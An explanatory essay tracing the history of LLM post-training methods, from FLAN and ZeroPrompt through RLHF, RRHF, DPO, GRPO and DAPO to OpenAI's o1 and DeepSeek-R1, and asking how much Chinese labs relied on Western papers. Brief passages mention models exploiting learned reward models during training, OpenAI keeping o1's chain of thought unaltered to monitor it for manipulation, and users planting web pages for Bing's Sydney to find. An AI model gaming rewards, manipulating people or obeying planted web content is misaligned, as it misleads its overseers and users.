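ZeroPrompt belongs to the first layer of the stack. Its starting point was FLAN, a 137-billion-parameter model that Wei, Bosma and colleagues fine-tuned on more than 60 datasets phrased as instructions (*Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, 2021). FLAN beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets, on kinds of task that its fine-tuning had not covered and with neither model given worked examples. T0, an 11-billion-parameter model from an international collaboration led by Hugging Face, followed in October 2021, with many phrasings of each task.

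In January 2022, Xu, Chen and colleagues extended the idea from dozens of tasks to about a thousand in *ZeroPrompt*. They combined 80 public Chinese datasets with more than 1,000 from Recurrent AI's production systems, covering topics such as refunds and heating supply. They trained on 824 of the 1,110 tasks and tested on the other 286. For classification tasks, they used only 128 examples per category.

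The number of training tasks strongly affected scores, especially for the smaller model. With 100 tasks, a model with 12 billion parameters scored 84.8 on unseen production tasks and one with 0.4 billion scored 70.5. With 800 tasks, they scored 89.4 and 87.3, so the small model nearly matched the large one with about a thirtieth of the compute. Training on more examples of fewer tasks was less effective. With 80 tasks and ten times as many examples of each, the small model scored only 82.5.

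However, Recurrent AI's unseen tasks came from the same business as its training tasks, and Xu and colleagues acknowledged that the benefit depends on this similarity. On public datasets, the average score did not rise steadily as they added production tasks.

ZeroPrompt was not independent of FLAN and T0, since Xu and colleagues wrote that they followed "the same framework". Their own contribution was the scale, though Wei and colleagues had already identified the number of datasets as one key to FLAN's success. ZeroPrompt also went further than FLAN by claiming that a small model can nearly match a large one, given enough tasks. Its range of tasks was narrower than in the instruction tuning behind later assistants. Most of them asked the model to classify a text or extract something from it, not to carry out whatever a user might request.

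ZeroPrompt appeared only four months after FLAN, but this is weak evidence that Recurrent AI had started before FLAN came out, because the company already had the datasets, and collecting and labeling them is usually the slow part of such a project. Other researchers had also published similar ideas earlier in 2021. Zhong and colleagues had converted many datasets into yes-or-no questions, and Mishra and colleagues had built a collection of tasks with written instructions. The two teams were also connected. ZeroPrompt's corresponding author, Zhilin Yang, had written the 2019 paper on the language model XLNet with Quoc Le of Google, the last author on FLAN. There is no sign that Yang heard about FLAN in advance, but it would be hard to say that the two groups worked in isolation.

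ZeroPrompt does shorten the Chinese lag in adopting instruction tuning, from thirteen months behind FLAN to four. Like GLM-130B, it mixed prompted tasks into pre-training, so it counts as instruction tuning by the same standard. It appeared in the same month that OpenAI made its InstructGPT models the default in its paid service, too early for that launch to have prompted it. Here a Chinese company responded to papers alone, whereas Chinese announcements of RLHF came only after ChatGPT.

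These two papers describe methods close to the Western ones, and both teams had read the Western papers before they published their own. Two papers can't rule out that some Chinese group was working independently.

### Whether anyone was bound to invent RLHF

Dependence on earlier papers is normal in research, and most Western laboratories would fail the same test. A broader form of the argument from inevitability doesn't require Chinese developers to have been original. It holds that if OpenAI had not developed RLHF, somebody else would have, and Chinese developers would have learned it from them. In January 2023, Christiano defended a version of this argument beneath his post on the forum LessWrong, arguing against Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum.

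Christiano wrote that RLHF "was definitely going to be done sooner or later". OpenAI had worked on it before it mattered commercially, and he thought others would have taken it up once it did. He pointed to John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3's success, so Christiano thought he would have arrived at RLHF or something equally good.

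Habryka replied that no other capabilities-focused laboratory had set up an RLHF pipeline between the releases of GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He excluded Anthropic because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. He put the interval at a year and a half, but it was closer to two and a half years, since GPT-3 appeared in mid-2020. The longer interval helps his case. He did not find Schulman a convincing example, because Schulman also had safety motives and worked alongside Christiano. Habryka wanted examples of RLHF teams at organisations not influenced by their circle.

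He also noticed an inconsistency. He recalled that over the previous two years, people had defended RLHF research to him partly by saying it probably wouldn't happen without them. Someone who claims this when seeking credit can't consistently say later, when the subject is harm, that the work was inevitable.

Diamante only partly fits the kind of example Habryka asked for. Baidu was a commercial company far from OpenAI's circle, and it had built a preference score by August 2022, but it had read that circle's papers and had not used reinforcement learning. The absence of other pipelines isn't conclusive either. Christiano would expect few companies to build one before there was money in it, and after ChatGPT nobody could observe what they would have done without OpenAI's example.

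The two men disagreed most about substitutes for RLHF. Christiano thought that imitating good answers worked nearly as well. As evidence, he compared two OpenAI models: text-davinci-002, trained by supervised learning on the outputs that human reviewers rated highest, and text-davinci-003, trained with PPO against a reward model. He considered the difference real but modest. He also thought that ChatGPT would have had a similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only on good dialogues. He attributed its success more to easy access, its design as a conversational assistant and the public's ignorance of how much models had improved than to RLHF.

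Habryka thought RLHF was far more flexible than supervised training. He argued that good examples for supervised training would have been much harder to produce and would have given less control over details such as whether the model says controversial things, which he saw as the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. Christiano disagreed, arguing that supervised data offers finer control, though with worse results overall, and that earlier chatbots had failed mainly because their underlying models were much weaker. Another participant suggested, as a compromise, that the two methods may differ little in how often they produce good answers but more in how well they prevent bad ones. If so, average quality would understate RLHF's value to a company worried about embarrassing replies.

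The comparison of the two OpenAI models is weaker evidence than it looks. Even the supervised model depended on human ratings, so it isn't an example of training without feedback. OpenAI may also have changed other things between the two. Users in the discussion disagreed about where the improvement came. One who worked with the models most days saw the big improvement with text-davinci-002, while another found ChatGPT plainly better at dialogue than that model. Baidu's ablation is at least a measurement, and it doesn't fully support either view. Supervised data gave the larger part of the gain, but the preference score still added a good deal.

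In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine, which seemed to provide a more dramatic test. The chatbot, known as Sydney, soon became notorious for hostile and unstable replies. The independent writer Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka took this as evidence that the next best technique did not produce an economically viable product, and predicted that Microsoft would need RLHF to fix it.

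Branwen himself acknowledged that Sydney could search the web and that users were deliberately planting pages for it to find, a complication that standard benchmarks of a model's accuracy don't cover. Another participant thought Microsoft had done the supervised training badly. Sydney repeated itself a lot, but text-davinci-002 and an early-2022 version of LaMDA did not, even though neither had gone through RLHF. Habryka conceded that poor data was a plausible explanation but remained sceptical, and offered to bet that further supervised training alone would leave Sydney with much worse failures than ChatGPT. Later accounts conflict on whether Microsoft had used RLHF, so Sydney is poor evidence for either side.

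Habryka estimated that ChatGPT increased AI investment by about $10 billion, and attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF. He put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, which makes $10 billion an increase of 2 to 5 percent. Christiano replied that an increase of that size might bring forward artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. Overall, he thought that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated eight to sixteen weeks, because he expected the extra money to go disproportionately to laboratories trying to build AGI and gave some weight to the possibility of a much more damaging race between companies.

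These figures concern the arrival date of a future technology and the effect of releasing a product, rather than publishing a paper. They don't show how long Chinese developers would have taken to adopt RLHF, since Baidu could have learned it a year later than it did with little effect on that arrival date.

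## Parallel inventions and methods that began in China

From 2023, Chinese groups published several post-training methods at about the same time as Western groups, and sometimes earlier. Someone who thinks the Western papers made little difference can present these as multiple discoveries, in which separate groups reach the same idea independently. Scholars have collected such cases for a century, usually to argue that inventions are inevitable.

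### How common multiple discovery is

*Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people made independently, such as calculus (Newton and Leibniz) and natural selection (Darwin and Wallace). The sociologist Robert Merton studied 264 cases with Elinor Barber, and argued in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961) that multiple discovery is the normal pattern in science. He thought many discoveries appear to have a single discoverer only because rivals gave up once somebody else had published. *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (Lemley, 2012) makes a similar case about famous technologies, with Edison, Bell and the Wright brothers as examples of inventors who had competitors close behind them.

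These lists establish that multiple discovery happens often, but not what share of discoveries are multiple, because nobody compiled a matching list of the discoveries that only one person made. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian Derek de Solla Price modeled discovery as a thousand people each reaching blindly for one of a thousand apples. On average, 368 apples get no hands, 368 get one, 184 get two and 61 get three. The model is crude, but the last two figures are close to the 179 pairs and 51 triplets in Merton's collection. In the model, 58 percent of the discoveries that anyone makes have only one discoverer.

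The lists also include discoveries made decades apart. Mendel published his laws of heredity in 1866, and three botanists reported much the same results in 1900. This counts as a multiple discovery, though historians still argue about how independent the botanists were. A 34-year delay would matter a great deal to anyone deciding whether to publish.

Ogburn and Thomas themselves pointed out the most important limitation for post-training. They thought an invention becomes likely when enough able people share the necessary existing knowledge. Darwin and Wallace, for instance, had both read Malthus. Two groups that reach the same idea in the same year have usually read the same literature, so their coincidence is much stronger evidence about the next step from that literature than about what either group would have done without it.

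### RRHF and DPO

In April 2023, about seven weeks before Stanford's DPO paper, researchers at Alibaba and Tsinghua University published *RRHF* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023). Like DPO, it trains a model on preferences without reinforcement learning. *RRHF* starts with several answers to the same prompt, which may come from the model itself, another model or a person. A reward model or human judges rank the answers, and the method then trains the model to assign higher probabilities to higher-ranked answers.

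Let p(y) be the log-probability of answer y under the model, divided by the number of tokens in y. The loss is

L = Σ max(0, p(worse) − p(better)) − log π(best),

where the sum runs over every pair of answers with different rewards. The last term is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the answer with the highest reward. DPO's loss for a pair is −log σ(s(preferred) − s(rejected)), where an answer's score s is β log(π/π₀) and π₀ is its probability under the starting model.

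Both methods raise the probability of preferred answers and lower that of rejected ones. Yuan and colleagues pointed out that their trained model could also serve as a reward model, since its probabilities rank answers. The same idea appears in the DPO paper's subtitle, *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*.

RRHF and DPO differ in how they treat a pair the model already ranks correctly. Suppose the better answer has an average log-probability of −1.2 per token and the worse one −1.0. RRHF's ranking term is then 0.2, and training raises the better answer's probability relative to the worse one's. If the values were reversed, the ranking term would be zero and have no effect on training. DPO instead measures how much the two answers' probabilities have changed from those of the starting model. At the beginning of training they haven't changed, so every pair has the same loss of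 0.69, whichever answer is more probable. As training goes on, DPO gives more weight to pairs that the model still ranks wrongly by this measure. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found that the model could degenerate without this weighting. RRHF has a cruder version of the weighting, which is either fully on or fully off.

DPO also has a better theoretical basis, because its loss follows from the standard RLHF objective. RRHF has no such derivation and no penalty for drift. Yuan and colleagues argued that it doesn't need the penalty, because the model doesn't generate new answers during training. They reported results about as good as PPO's, but the test was small. In 100 comparisons, human judges preferred RRHF's answer 27 times and PPO's 25 times, and called the rest ties.

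RRHF is closely related to DPO but lacks its central derivation. By the standard used for the 2022 papers, the part they share counts as independent of DPO, since the Chinese paper came first and the two teams have no author in common. Google researchers published a third variant, SLiC-HF, in May 2023. If Stanford had withheld its paper, a Chinese developer who wanted to avoid reinforcement learning would already have had a usable method, so the delay for this layer would have been close to zero. Quality might have suffered somewhat, since DeepSeek chose DPO for its January 2024 model when RRHF was also available.

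RRHF still relied heavily on Western work. Yuan and colleagues described InstructGPT's three steps and set out to simplify them. They trained and tested on Anthropic's public dataset of helpful and harmless replies, using Meta's LLaMA model and Stanford's Alpaca, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned on instructions. Their method added about 30 lines to Stanford's training code. They credited the idea of a ranking loss on the model's own probabilities to earlier research at American institutions on summarizing documents.

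### GRPO, ReMax and RLOO

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) belongs to another group of methods, which were designed to reduce the computing resources that reinforcement learning needs. PPO uses a second network, the value model, to distinguish an answer that did better than expected from one that scored well only because the question was easy. The value model is usually about as large as the language model itself. *ReMax* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports that in one test with a 7-billion-parameter model, the value model and its training components took up 46 percent of the GPU memory. The value model is also hard to train, because it has to make a prediction at every token but the reward arrives only at the end of an answer.

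Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, replaced the prediction with a comparison among answers to the same question. GRPO works as follows.

1. The model writes a group of answers to one question. DeepSeek used 64.
2. A reward model, or a program that checks the result, gives each answer a reward.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage, A, which applies to every token in the answer.
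4. For each token, let ρ be its probability under the model being trained, divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. Training maximises min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A), averaged over the tokens in each answer and then over the answers, minus a penalty for drift. The clip function holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, the same kind of limit as in PPO.
5. The updated model writes new answers, and the process repeats.

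If four answers receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, where 1 means correct, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. The model becomes more likely to write the correct answers and less likely to write the others. If only one of the four is correct, its advantage is +1.73 and each wrong answer's is −0.58, so a correct answer gets more weight when it is rare. If all four are correct, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

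Li and colleagues published ReMax in October 2023, four months before GRPO. Researchers at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, led the work, so it counts as Chinese here. ReMax compares a randomly sampled answer with the model's "greedy" answer, which the model produces by choosing the most probable token each time. Li and colleagues reported that ReMax ran about 1.6 times as fast as PPO.

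In February 2024, seventeen days after DeepSeek's paper, the Canadian company Cohere published its own method, RLOO, in *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024). RLOO compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt. The table applies the three methods to the same four rewards.

| Method | What each reward is compared with | Advantages for rewards 1, 0, 0, 1 |
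|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Group mean, then divided by the standard deviation | +1, −1, −1, +1 |
| RLOO | Mean of the other three answers | +0.67, −0.67, −0.67, +0.67 |
| ReMax, if the greedy answer is correct | The greedy answer's reward | 0, −1, −1, 0 |
| ReMax, if the greedy answer is wrong | The greedy answer's reward | +1, 0, 0, +1 |

GRPO and RLOO differ here only by a constant factor. GRPO also adds clipping, but this had no effect in DeepSeek's own experiment. Shao and colleagues updated the model only once after each round of sampling, so ρ was exactly 1 at the update and there was nothing to clip. Ahmadian and colleagues found that clipping rarely mattered in their setting either. It affected less than 5 percent of the loss on average, and removing it from PPO did no meaningful harm. *One Framework to Rule Them All*, a 2025 comparison of such methods, likewise describes the three as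 differing slightly in their choice of baseline, the quantity each reward is compared with.

GRPO and RLOO are the best example of multiple discovery in this history. Cohere's RLOO paper came out seventeen days after DeepSeek's GRPO paper, too soon for Cohere to have read it and then run its own experiments, and the two teams have no author in common. Cohere did know about ReMax, which it cited as concurrent work.

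The underlying idea was several years old, though. *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!* (Kool, van Hoof and Welling, 2019) used other samples for the same input as a baseline when training a model on the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest route through a set of cities. Ahmadian and colleagues took their formula from this paper. Kool and his co-authors credited it to Mnih and Rezende (2016) in the slides for *Estimating Gradients for Discrete Distributions by Sampling Without Replacement* (2020). The groups' contribution in 2023 and 2024 was to recognise that an old technique suited language models, with which a developer can easily generate many answers to one question.

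Training with this method on about 144,000 questions raised the score of DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model from 82.9 to 88.2 percent on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and from 46.8 to 51.7 percent on MATH, a set of competition problems. These gains come from the reinforcement learning stage as a whole, so they do not show how the method compares with PPO.

### DAPO and GSPO

Chinese companies then improved on GRPO. ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong published *DAPO* (2025) in March. *DAPO* makes four main changes to address problems such as unstable training and models settling too early on a narrow range of answers.

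DAPO's first change lets token probabilities rise further than they can fall, by raising the upper limit and leaving the lower one unchanged. With an upper limit of 20 percent, a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before the incentive to raise it further disappears, while a probability of 0.9 can rise to 1. Rare but useful tokens therefore gain probability very slowly under that limit.

DAPO also replaces any question for which the model's sampled answers are all correct or all incorrect, since these questions provide no training signal under GRPO. It weights all the tokens in a group equally, whereas under GRPO a token in a 900-token answer counts one-ninth as much as a token in a 100-token answer. This matters when a model reasons at length. Finally, DAPO adjusts the reward for answers that exceed the length limit, because cutting off good reasoning and marking it wrong would add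 noise.

DAPO scored 50 percent on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, using a 32-billion-parameter base model from Alibaba. This beat DeepSeek's earlier result from the same base model. ByteDance and its partners complained that OpenAI and DeepSeek had both concealed key details of their reasoning models. They released their whole system, which filled gaps left by DeepSeek, also a Chinese company.

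Alibaba's Qwen team followed with *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025), or GSPO, in July. The team objected that GRPO gives a reward to a whole answer but clips individual tokens. GSPO clips whole answers instead, according to the ratio

s = (ρ₁ × ρ₂ × … × ρₙ)^(1/n),

where n is the number of tokens. This is the geometric mean of GRPO's token ratios, as *HISPO* (2026), a later proposal in the same line, puts it. Taking the root is essential for long answers. If each of 1,000 tokens becomes 1 percent more probable, the plain product of the ratios is about 21,000, while the geometric mean is just 1.01.

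The Qwen team developed GSPO partly to stabilise the training of mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) tested why GSPO works by training such a model from Alibaba with and without the weight s on each answer, keeping the clipping both times. The learning curves mostly overlapped. Clipping whole answers may therefore be the useful part of GSPO, and the reasoning behind the weight may matter less than the team thought.

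DAPO and GSPO are modest changes, but they matter for the question of delay because they build directly on a Chinese method. Chinese laboratories could probably have continued this work at about the same pace if Western laboratories had stopped publishing in early 2024, but not if they had stopped in 2017.

### Western laboratories that adopted them

The Allen Institute for AI used PPO for Tülu 3 in November 2024 and switched to GRPO for Tülu 3.1 in February 2025. In the spring of 2025, Microsoft used GRPO for Phi-4-reasoning-plus and NVIDIA used it for Llama-Nemotron Ultra. Mistral, a French company, reported in June that it had trained its reasoning model Magistral with a modified GRPO that included DAPO's higher upper limit. The Allen Institute's Olmo 3, released in November 2025, combined GRPO with several of DAPO's changes.

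The public evidence for 2026 is less specific. Lambert, who led post-training at the Allen Institute, cites both DAPO and GSPO in his textbook. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose too little about their algorithms for outsiders to know whether they use any of these methods. Epoch AI notes that knowledge flows in both directions, especially when Chinese companies release their models openly, and that large laboratories still follow the academic literature.

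The Allen Institute adopted GRPO a year after DeepSeek published it, but only a few weeks after the release of DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that made it famous. Baidu similarly adopted RLHF a year after InstructGPT and a few months after ChatGPT. The Allen Institute's lag doesn't show that Western researchers were incapable of inventing GRPO, since Cohere had published a nearly identical method in the same month as DeepSeek. Baidu's lag likewise should not be taken as evidence that Chinese researchers were incapable of inventing RLHF.

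### From improving a method to inventing it

These cases are good evidence that Chinese researchers could invent methods, not only copy them. RRHF came before DPO, ReMax came before RLOO, and Western laboratories adopted GRPO because it was useful.

But each method addresses a problem that Western papers had raised. DeepSeek called GRPO a variant of PPO. ReMax and RRHF both start from the criticism that PPO is too complicated and needs too many computing resources for training language models on human feedback. Researchers could only make that criticism after someone had shown that PPO worked for this purpose and was worth the trouble. If OpenAI had kept its results secret, Chinese researchers would have had much less reason to look for a simpler, more efficient version. Removing a component from a working system is also easier than building the system, because researchers already know what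 results the simpler version has to match.

A serious argument in the other direction is that PPO may have been a detour. A group that had never heard of RLHF could have gone straight to something simpler, and Baidu was already close. Diamante, its 2022 chatbot, combined supervised training on the best reply with a loss that ranked replies by a learned score. RRHF has the same two parts, except that it ranks replies by the model's own probabilities. Replacing the score with those probabilities would have trained the chatbot to produce preferred replies without reinforcement learning, and so avoided the damage to its language that Baidu's researchers had worried about in 2019. The idea of ranking by probability was available from research on summarization, which alignment laboratories did not control.

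This is the strongest argument for a short delay that the record after 2022 supports. It is better than a general appeal to multiple discovery because it identifies the missing step, but it still relies on hindsight. The Diamante team had read about RLHF by August 2022 and did not take that step, and the Alibaba team took it only after ChatGPT, when they already had InstructGPT's recipe. A step that looks small afterwards can go untaken for years, as the eight years between the 2016 baseline and its use in GRPO and RLOO suggest.

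### Does invention follow compute?

Epoch AI gives a more general reason to doubt that Chinese laboratories would have taken the first steps. It argues that the companies with the most compute have made most of the notable innovations. Its examples are transformer-based language models, scaling laws (which predict how a model improves with more compute and data) and reasoning models, all from OpenAI or Google. Epoch AI says DeepSeek's researchers showed great taste in inventing GRPO, and accepts that a shortage of compute may push a laboratory to try riskier and more efficient ideas. But it still expects richer laboratories to find new methods at least as fast.

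One reason is that testing whether an idea still works in a large model takes a lot of compute, and AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments. Another is pay, which Epoch AI estimates at about $350,000 a year for junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. After adjusting for the cost of living, the American salaries are still around twice as high, which helps those companies hire the best people, including many from China.

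The best reply is that these inventions may not have needed so much compute. Epoch AI raises this possibility in a note, but still finds it telling that compute-rich laboratories developed them. That answer is weak for post-training. Rafailov and colleagues worked at a university and tested DPO on models with no more than 6 billion parameters. Alibaba's researchers usually trained RRHF in four to six hours on eight A100 chips, the same number that Baidu used to fine-tune Diamante. OpenAI's reinforcement learning for InstructGPT also took little compute compared with pre-training GPT-3. A company such as Baidu would have had enough compute to invent most of the post-training stack.

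Epoch AI's comparison can't separate OpenAI's compute from its other advantages. Some OpenAI researchers wanted to train models on human judgements for safety reasons, years before doing so was profitable. If other laboratories lacked motive rather than compute, a Chinese laboratory with ten times the compute might still not have started on RLHF in 2017, and one with modest compute might have developed it in 2022, when Baidu was looking for a way to make a dull chatbot more engaging.

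The reply is less convincing for reasoning models, the only one of Epoch AI's three examples that belongs to post-training. Part of the discovery was that models keep improving as a developer runs more reinforcement learning, and a laboratory can find that out only by running a lot of it.

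## A test case: OpenAI's o1 and the Chinese reasoning models

OpenAI announced its reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without publishing the method behind it. This is the closest thing on record to an experiment in withholding a post-training recipe. Ten weeks later DeepSeek released a model that it claimed matched o1's preview version at mathematics, and within about four months of OpenAI's announcement DeepSeek had published its own recipe. That short interval limits how much this kind of secrecy can achieve. But OpenAI revealed a good deal about the method in its announcement, and DeepSeek was unusually well prepared to use that information.

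### What OpenAI disclosed

A reasoning model writes out its intermediate working in ordinary text, called a chain of thought, before it answers. OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024 in *Learning to reason with LLMs*. OpenAI attributed the model's ability to a large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm that needed little data and taught the model to use its chain of thought productively. Two charts showed that o1's accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition rose smoothly with the compute used for reinforcement learning and with the compute used to think about each question.

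OpenAI said the model had learned to notice and correct its mistakes, break a hard step into easier ones, and try another approach when the current one fails. It published examples of o1-preview's chains of thought on several difficult problems, along with test scores. GPT-4o, its best-known model at the time, solved 12 percent of the 2024 AIME problems. The full o1 solved 74 percent with one attempt at each, and 83 percent when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers. The preview version, the only one customers could use at first, solved 45 percent.

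OpenAI did not disclose what earned a reward, which algorithm it used, which base model it started from or what problems it trained on. Users saw only a summary of each chain of thought. OpenAI said it wanted to be able to monitor an unaltered chain for signs that the model was manipulating people, so it could not also train the chain to be presentable. It listed "competitive advantage" among its other reasons. Three o1 researchers gave much the same information in a talk posted on 4 October, OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), again mentioning reinforcement learning, sub-steps and error correction.

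A competitor therefore knew what kind of training to try, what successful output looked like, and that more compute would keep helping. It still had to work out how to define the reward, what data to use, and how to keep a long training run stable.

### Who followed, and when

DeepSeek released R1-Lite-Preview on 20 November 2024, 69 days after OpenAI's announcement. DeepSeek claimed that the model matched o1-preview on AIME and MATH, published its own chart of accuracy rising with the length of the reasoning, and let users read that reasoning as the model produced it. Alibaba followed a week later with a 32-billion-parameter model, Qwen's *QwQ 32B Preview* (2024). Willison's *QwQ* (2024) called it clearly inspired by o1. Alibaba published no research paper with the model, according to ETCentric's *Qwen with Questions* (2024), so the release is poor evidence of how closely Alibaba had reproduced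 OpenAI's method.

DeepSeek released the full R1, with its weights and a detailed paper, on 20 January 2025. Moonshot AI, a start-up in Beijing, described its Kimi k1.5 model the same month in a report that *Beyond Model Scaling* (2026) lists as *Kimi k1.5: Scaling reinforcement learning with LLMs*. The Kimi report's authors include Zhilin Yang, who had been the corresponding author of ZeroPrompt.

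Western companies were following OpenAI too.

| Developer | Reasoning model | Released | Days after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | R1-Lite-Preview | 20 November 2024 | 69 |
| Alibaba | QwQ-32B-Preview | 27 November 2024 | 76 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 19 December 2024 | 98 |
| DeepSeek | R1 | 20 January 2025 | 130 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi k1.5 | January 2025 | about 130 |
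| xAI | Grok 3 | 17 February 2025 | 158 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 165 |
| Mistral | Magistral | 10 June 2025 | 271 |

Two Chinese companies released previews before Google, which had far more compute and had invented the transformer. The interval after o1 therefore can't measure how far behind Chinese developers were. It isn't good evidence that they were ahead of Google either, because release dates depend on what a company is willing to release. Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic had reimplemented reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement. If this is true, Anthropic waited another five months to sell one, whereas DeepSeek could release an unfinished preview on its chat site at little risk.

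The rumour also affects whether DeepSeek could have started after the announcement and finished within 69 days. If a well-prepared laboratory needed only two weeks, DeepSeek had ample time between 12 September and 20 November, but the dates alone are not enough to establish whether it started after the announcement.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, by applying only reinforcement learning to its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base (Guo, Yang et al., 2025, *DeepSeek-R1*). The base model has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. The researchers skipped supervised fine-tuning because they suspected that human examples of reasoning would limit what the model tried.

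1. A template told the model to write its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another.
2. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, each up to 32,768 tokens long. DeepSeek doubled this limit late in training.
3. A program checked each answer and gave it a reward for accuracy and a reward for format, with equal weight.
4. DeepSeek used GRPO to update the model on these rewards.

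DeepSeek repeated this for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, generating about 5.3 million answers in total. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, and it reached 86.7 percent when DeepSeek took the most common of several answers to each question. Its responses grew longer throughout training. Nobody had given it examples of checking its work, but it did so increasingly often, and at one point it began using the word "wait" much more when reconsidering a step.

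R1-Zero was a poor product. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, and its training had covered little besides problems with checkable answers. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to the base model and trained it in four stages.

1. **Supervised start.** DeepSeek collected thousands of R1-Zero's correct solutions. Human annotators rewrote some of them in a conversational style, a language model rewrote the rest to match, and people checked the results. DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on these.
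2. **Reinforcement learning on reasoning.** This resembled R1-Zero's training, with an extra reward for keeping to one language. That reward slightly lowered performance, but DeepSeek accepted the loss because people found the output easier to read.
3. **Supervised fine-tuning on a larger scale.** The model from the previous stage wrote many solutions and DeepSeek kept the correct ones, about 600,000 in all. It added about 200,000 examples of other work, such as writing and translation, partly reused from V3's own post-training.
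4. **Reinforcement learning on everything.** Programs still scored the reasoning tasks. For other requests, DeepSeek used two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. It had trained the first on 66,000 pairs of answers that V3 had judged, and the second on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe.

The results by stage show which stage produced which abilities. IFEval measures how well a model follows explicit instructions, and ArenaHard approximates user preferences.

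| Model | Last stage of training | AIME 2024 | IFEval | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9 | 46.6 | 53.6 |
| R1 Dev1 | Supervised start | 59.0 | 71.7 | 77.0 |
| R1 Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 72.0 | 73.2 |
| R1 Dev3 | Larger supervised fine-tuning | 78.1 | 78.1 | 75.6 |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning on everything | 79.8 | 83.3 | 92.3 |

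R1 was barely better than R1-Zero at competition mathematics. The later training stages mostly turned a good problem-solver into an assistant, using older methods from the stack. Guo and colleagues described supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning as the conventional framework and credited it to InstructGPT. DeepSeek therefore reproduced one withheld method and relied on several published ones.

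*DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* reports that R1 beat o1 on five of eleven benchmarks in DeepSeek's own tests. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth as much total training compute as o1, although its figure for o1 is speculative and assumes OpenAI built the model on GPT-4o. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, training R1 cost the equivalent of $294,000, on top of roughly $6 million for the base model. These figures cover the training itself, and developing the method presumably cost more.

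OpenAI's secrecy did cause DeepSeek some wasted work. The first version of DeepSeek's paper describes failed attempts at rewarding individual steps of reasoning, which OpenAI had recommended in a 2023 paper, and at tree search, in which the model explores many partial solutions. DeepSeek also avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had observed that models find ways to exploit them during long training runs. If OpenAI had published what it rewarded, DeepSeek could have skipped at least some of these experiments.

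### What weakens the test

DeepSeek already had most of what it needed to build a reasoning model. Its researcher Junxiao Song, a core contributor to R1, had proposed GRPO and introduced rule-based rewards for mathematics. Before any reinforcement learning, its base model, V3-Base, solved 15.6 percent of the AIME problems, slightly more than OpenAI reported for GPT-4o. The model's pre-training data contained many worked solutions, and DeepSeek thought this was why the model could produce plausible attempts for reinforcement learning to select from.

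GRPO was probably the most replaceable of these ingredients. Guo and colleagues compared it with PPO on MATH, using a 16-billion-parameter model. PPO did considerably worse with the default value of one setting, but came close to GRPO once they tuned that setting. Lacking GRPO would have been a much smaller problem than lacking a strong base model, because a laboratory could have used PPO, a published Western algorithm, with some extra memory and tuning.

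The announcement also gave DeepSeek evidence that accuracy would keep rising with more training and longer answers, which would have been expensive to obtain on its own. In DeepSeek's original GRPO experiments, a small model had gained only about five points on MATH, with answers of no more than 1,024 tokens. That result gave little reason to expect that a far longer run, with answers thirty times as long, would take a larger model from 16 to 78 percent on AIME. With OpenAI's charts, a manager deciding whether to commit chips to such a run no longer had to bet that accuracy would keep rising.

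The timing fits this explanation. DeepSeek had GRPO for seven months before OpenAI announced o1 but released no reasoning model in that time. It then released one within ten weeks of the announcement. Baidu's response to ChatGPT had followed the same pattern. It seems more likely that o1 changed DeepSeek's priorities, or at least sped up a project it had been pursuing at a low level, than that DeepSeek was waiting for a strong enough base model. V3 was not finished until late 2024, but R1-Lite-Preview had fewer parameters than R1, so DeepSeek must have had an adequate, smaller base model before then.

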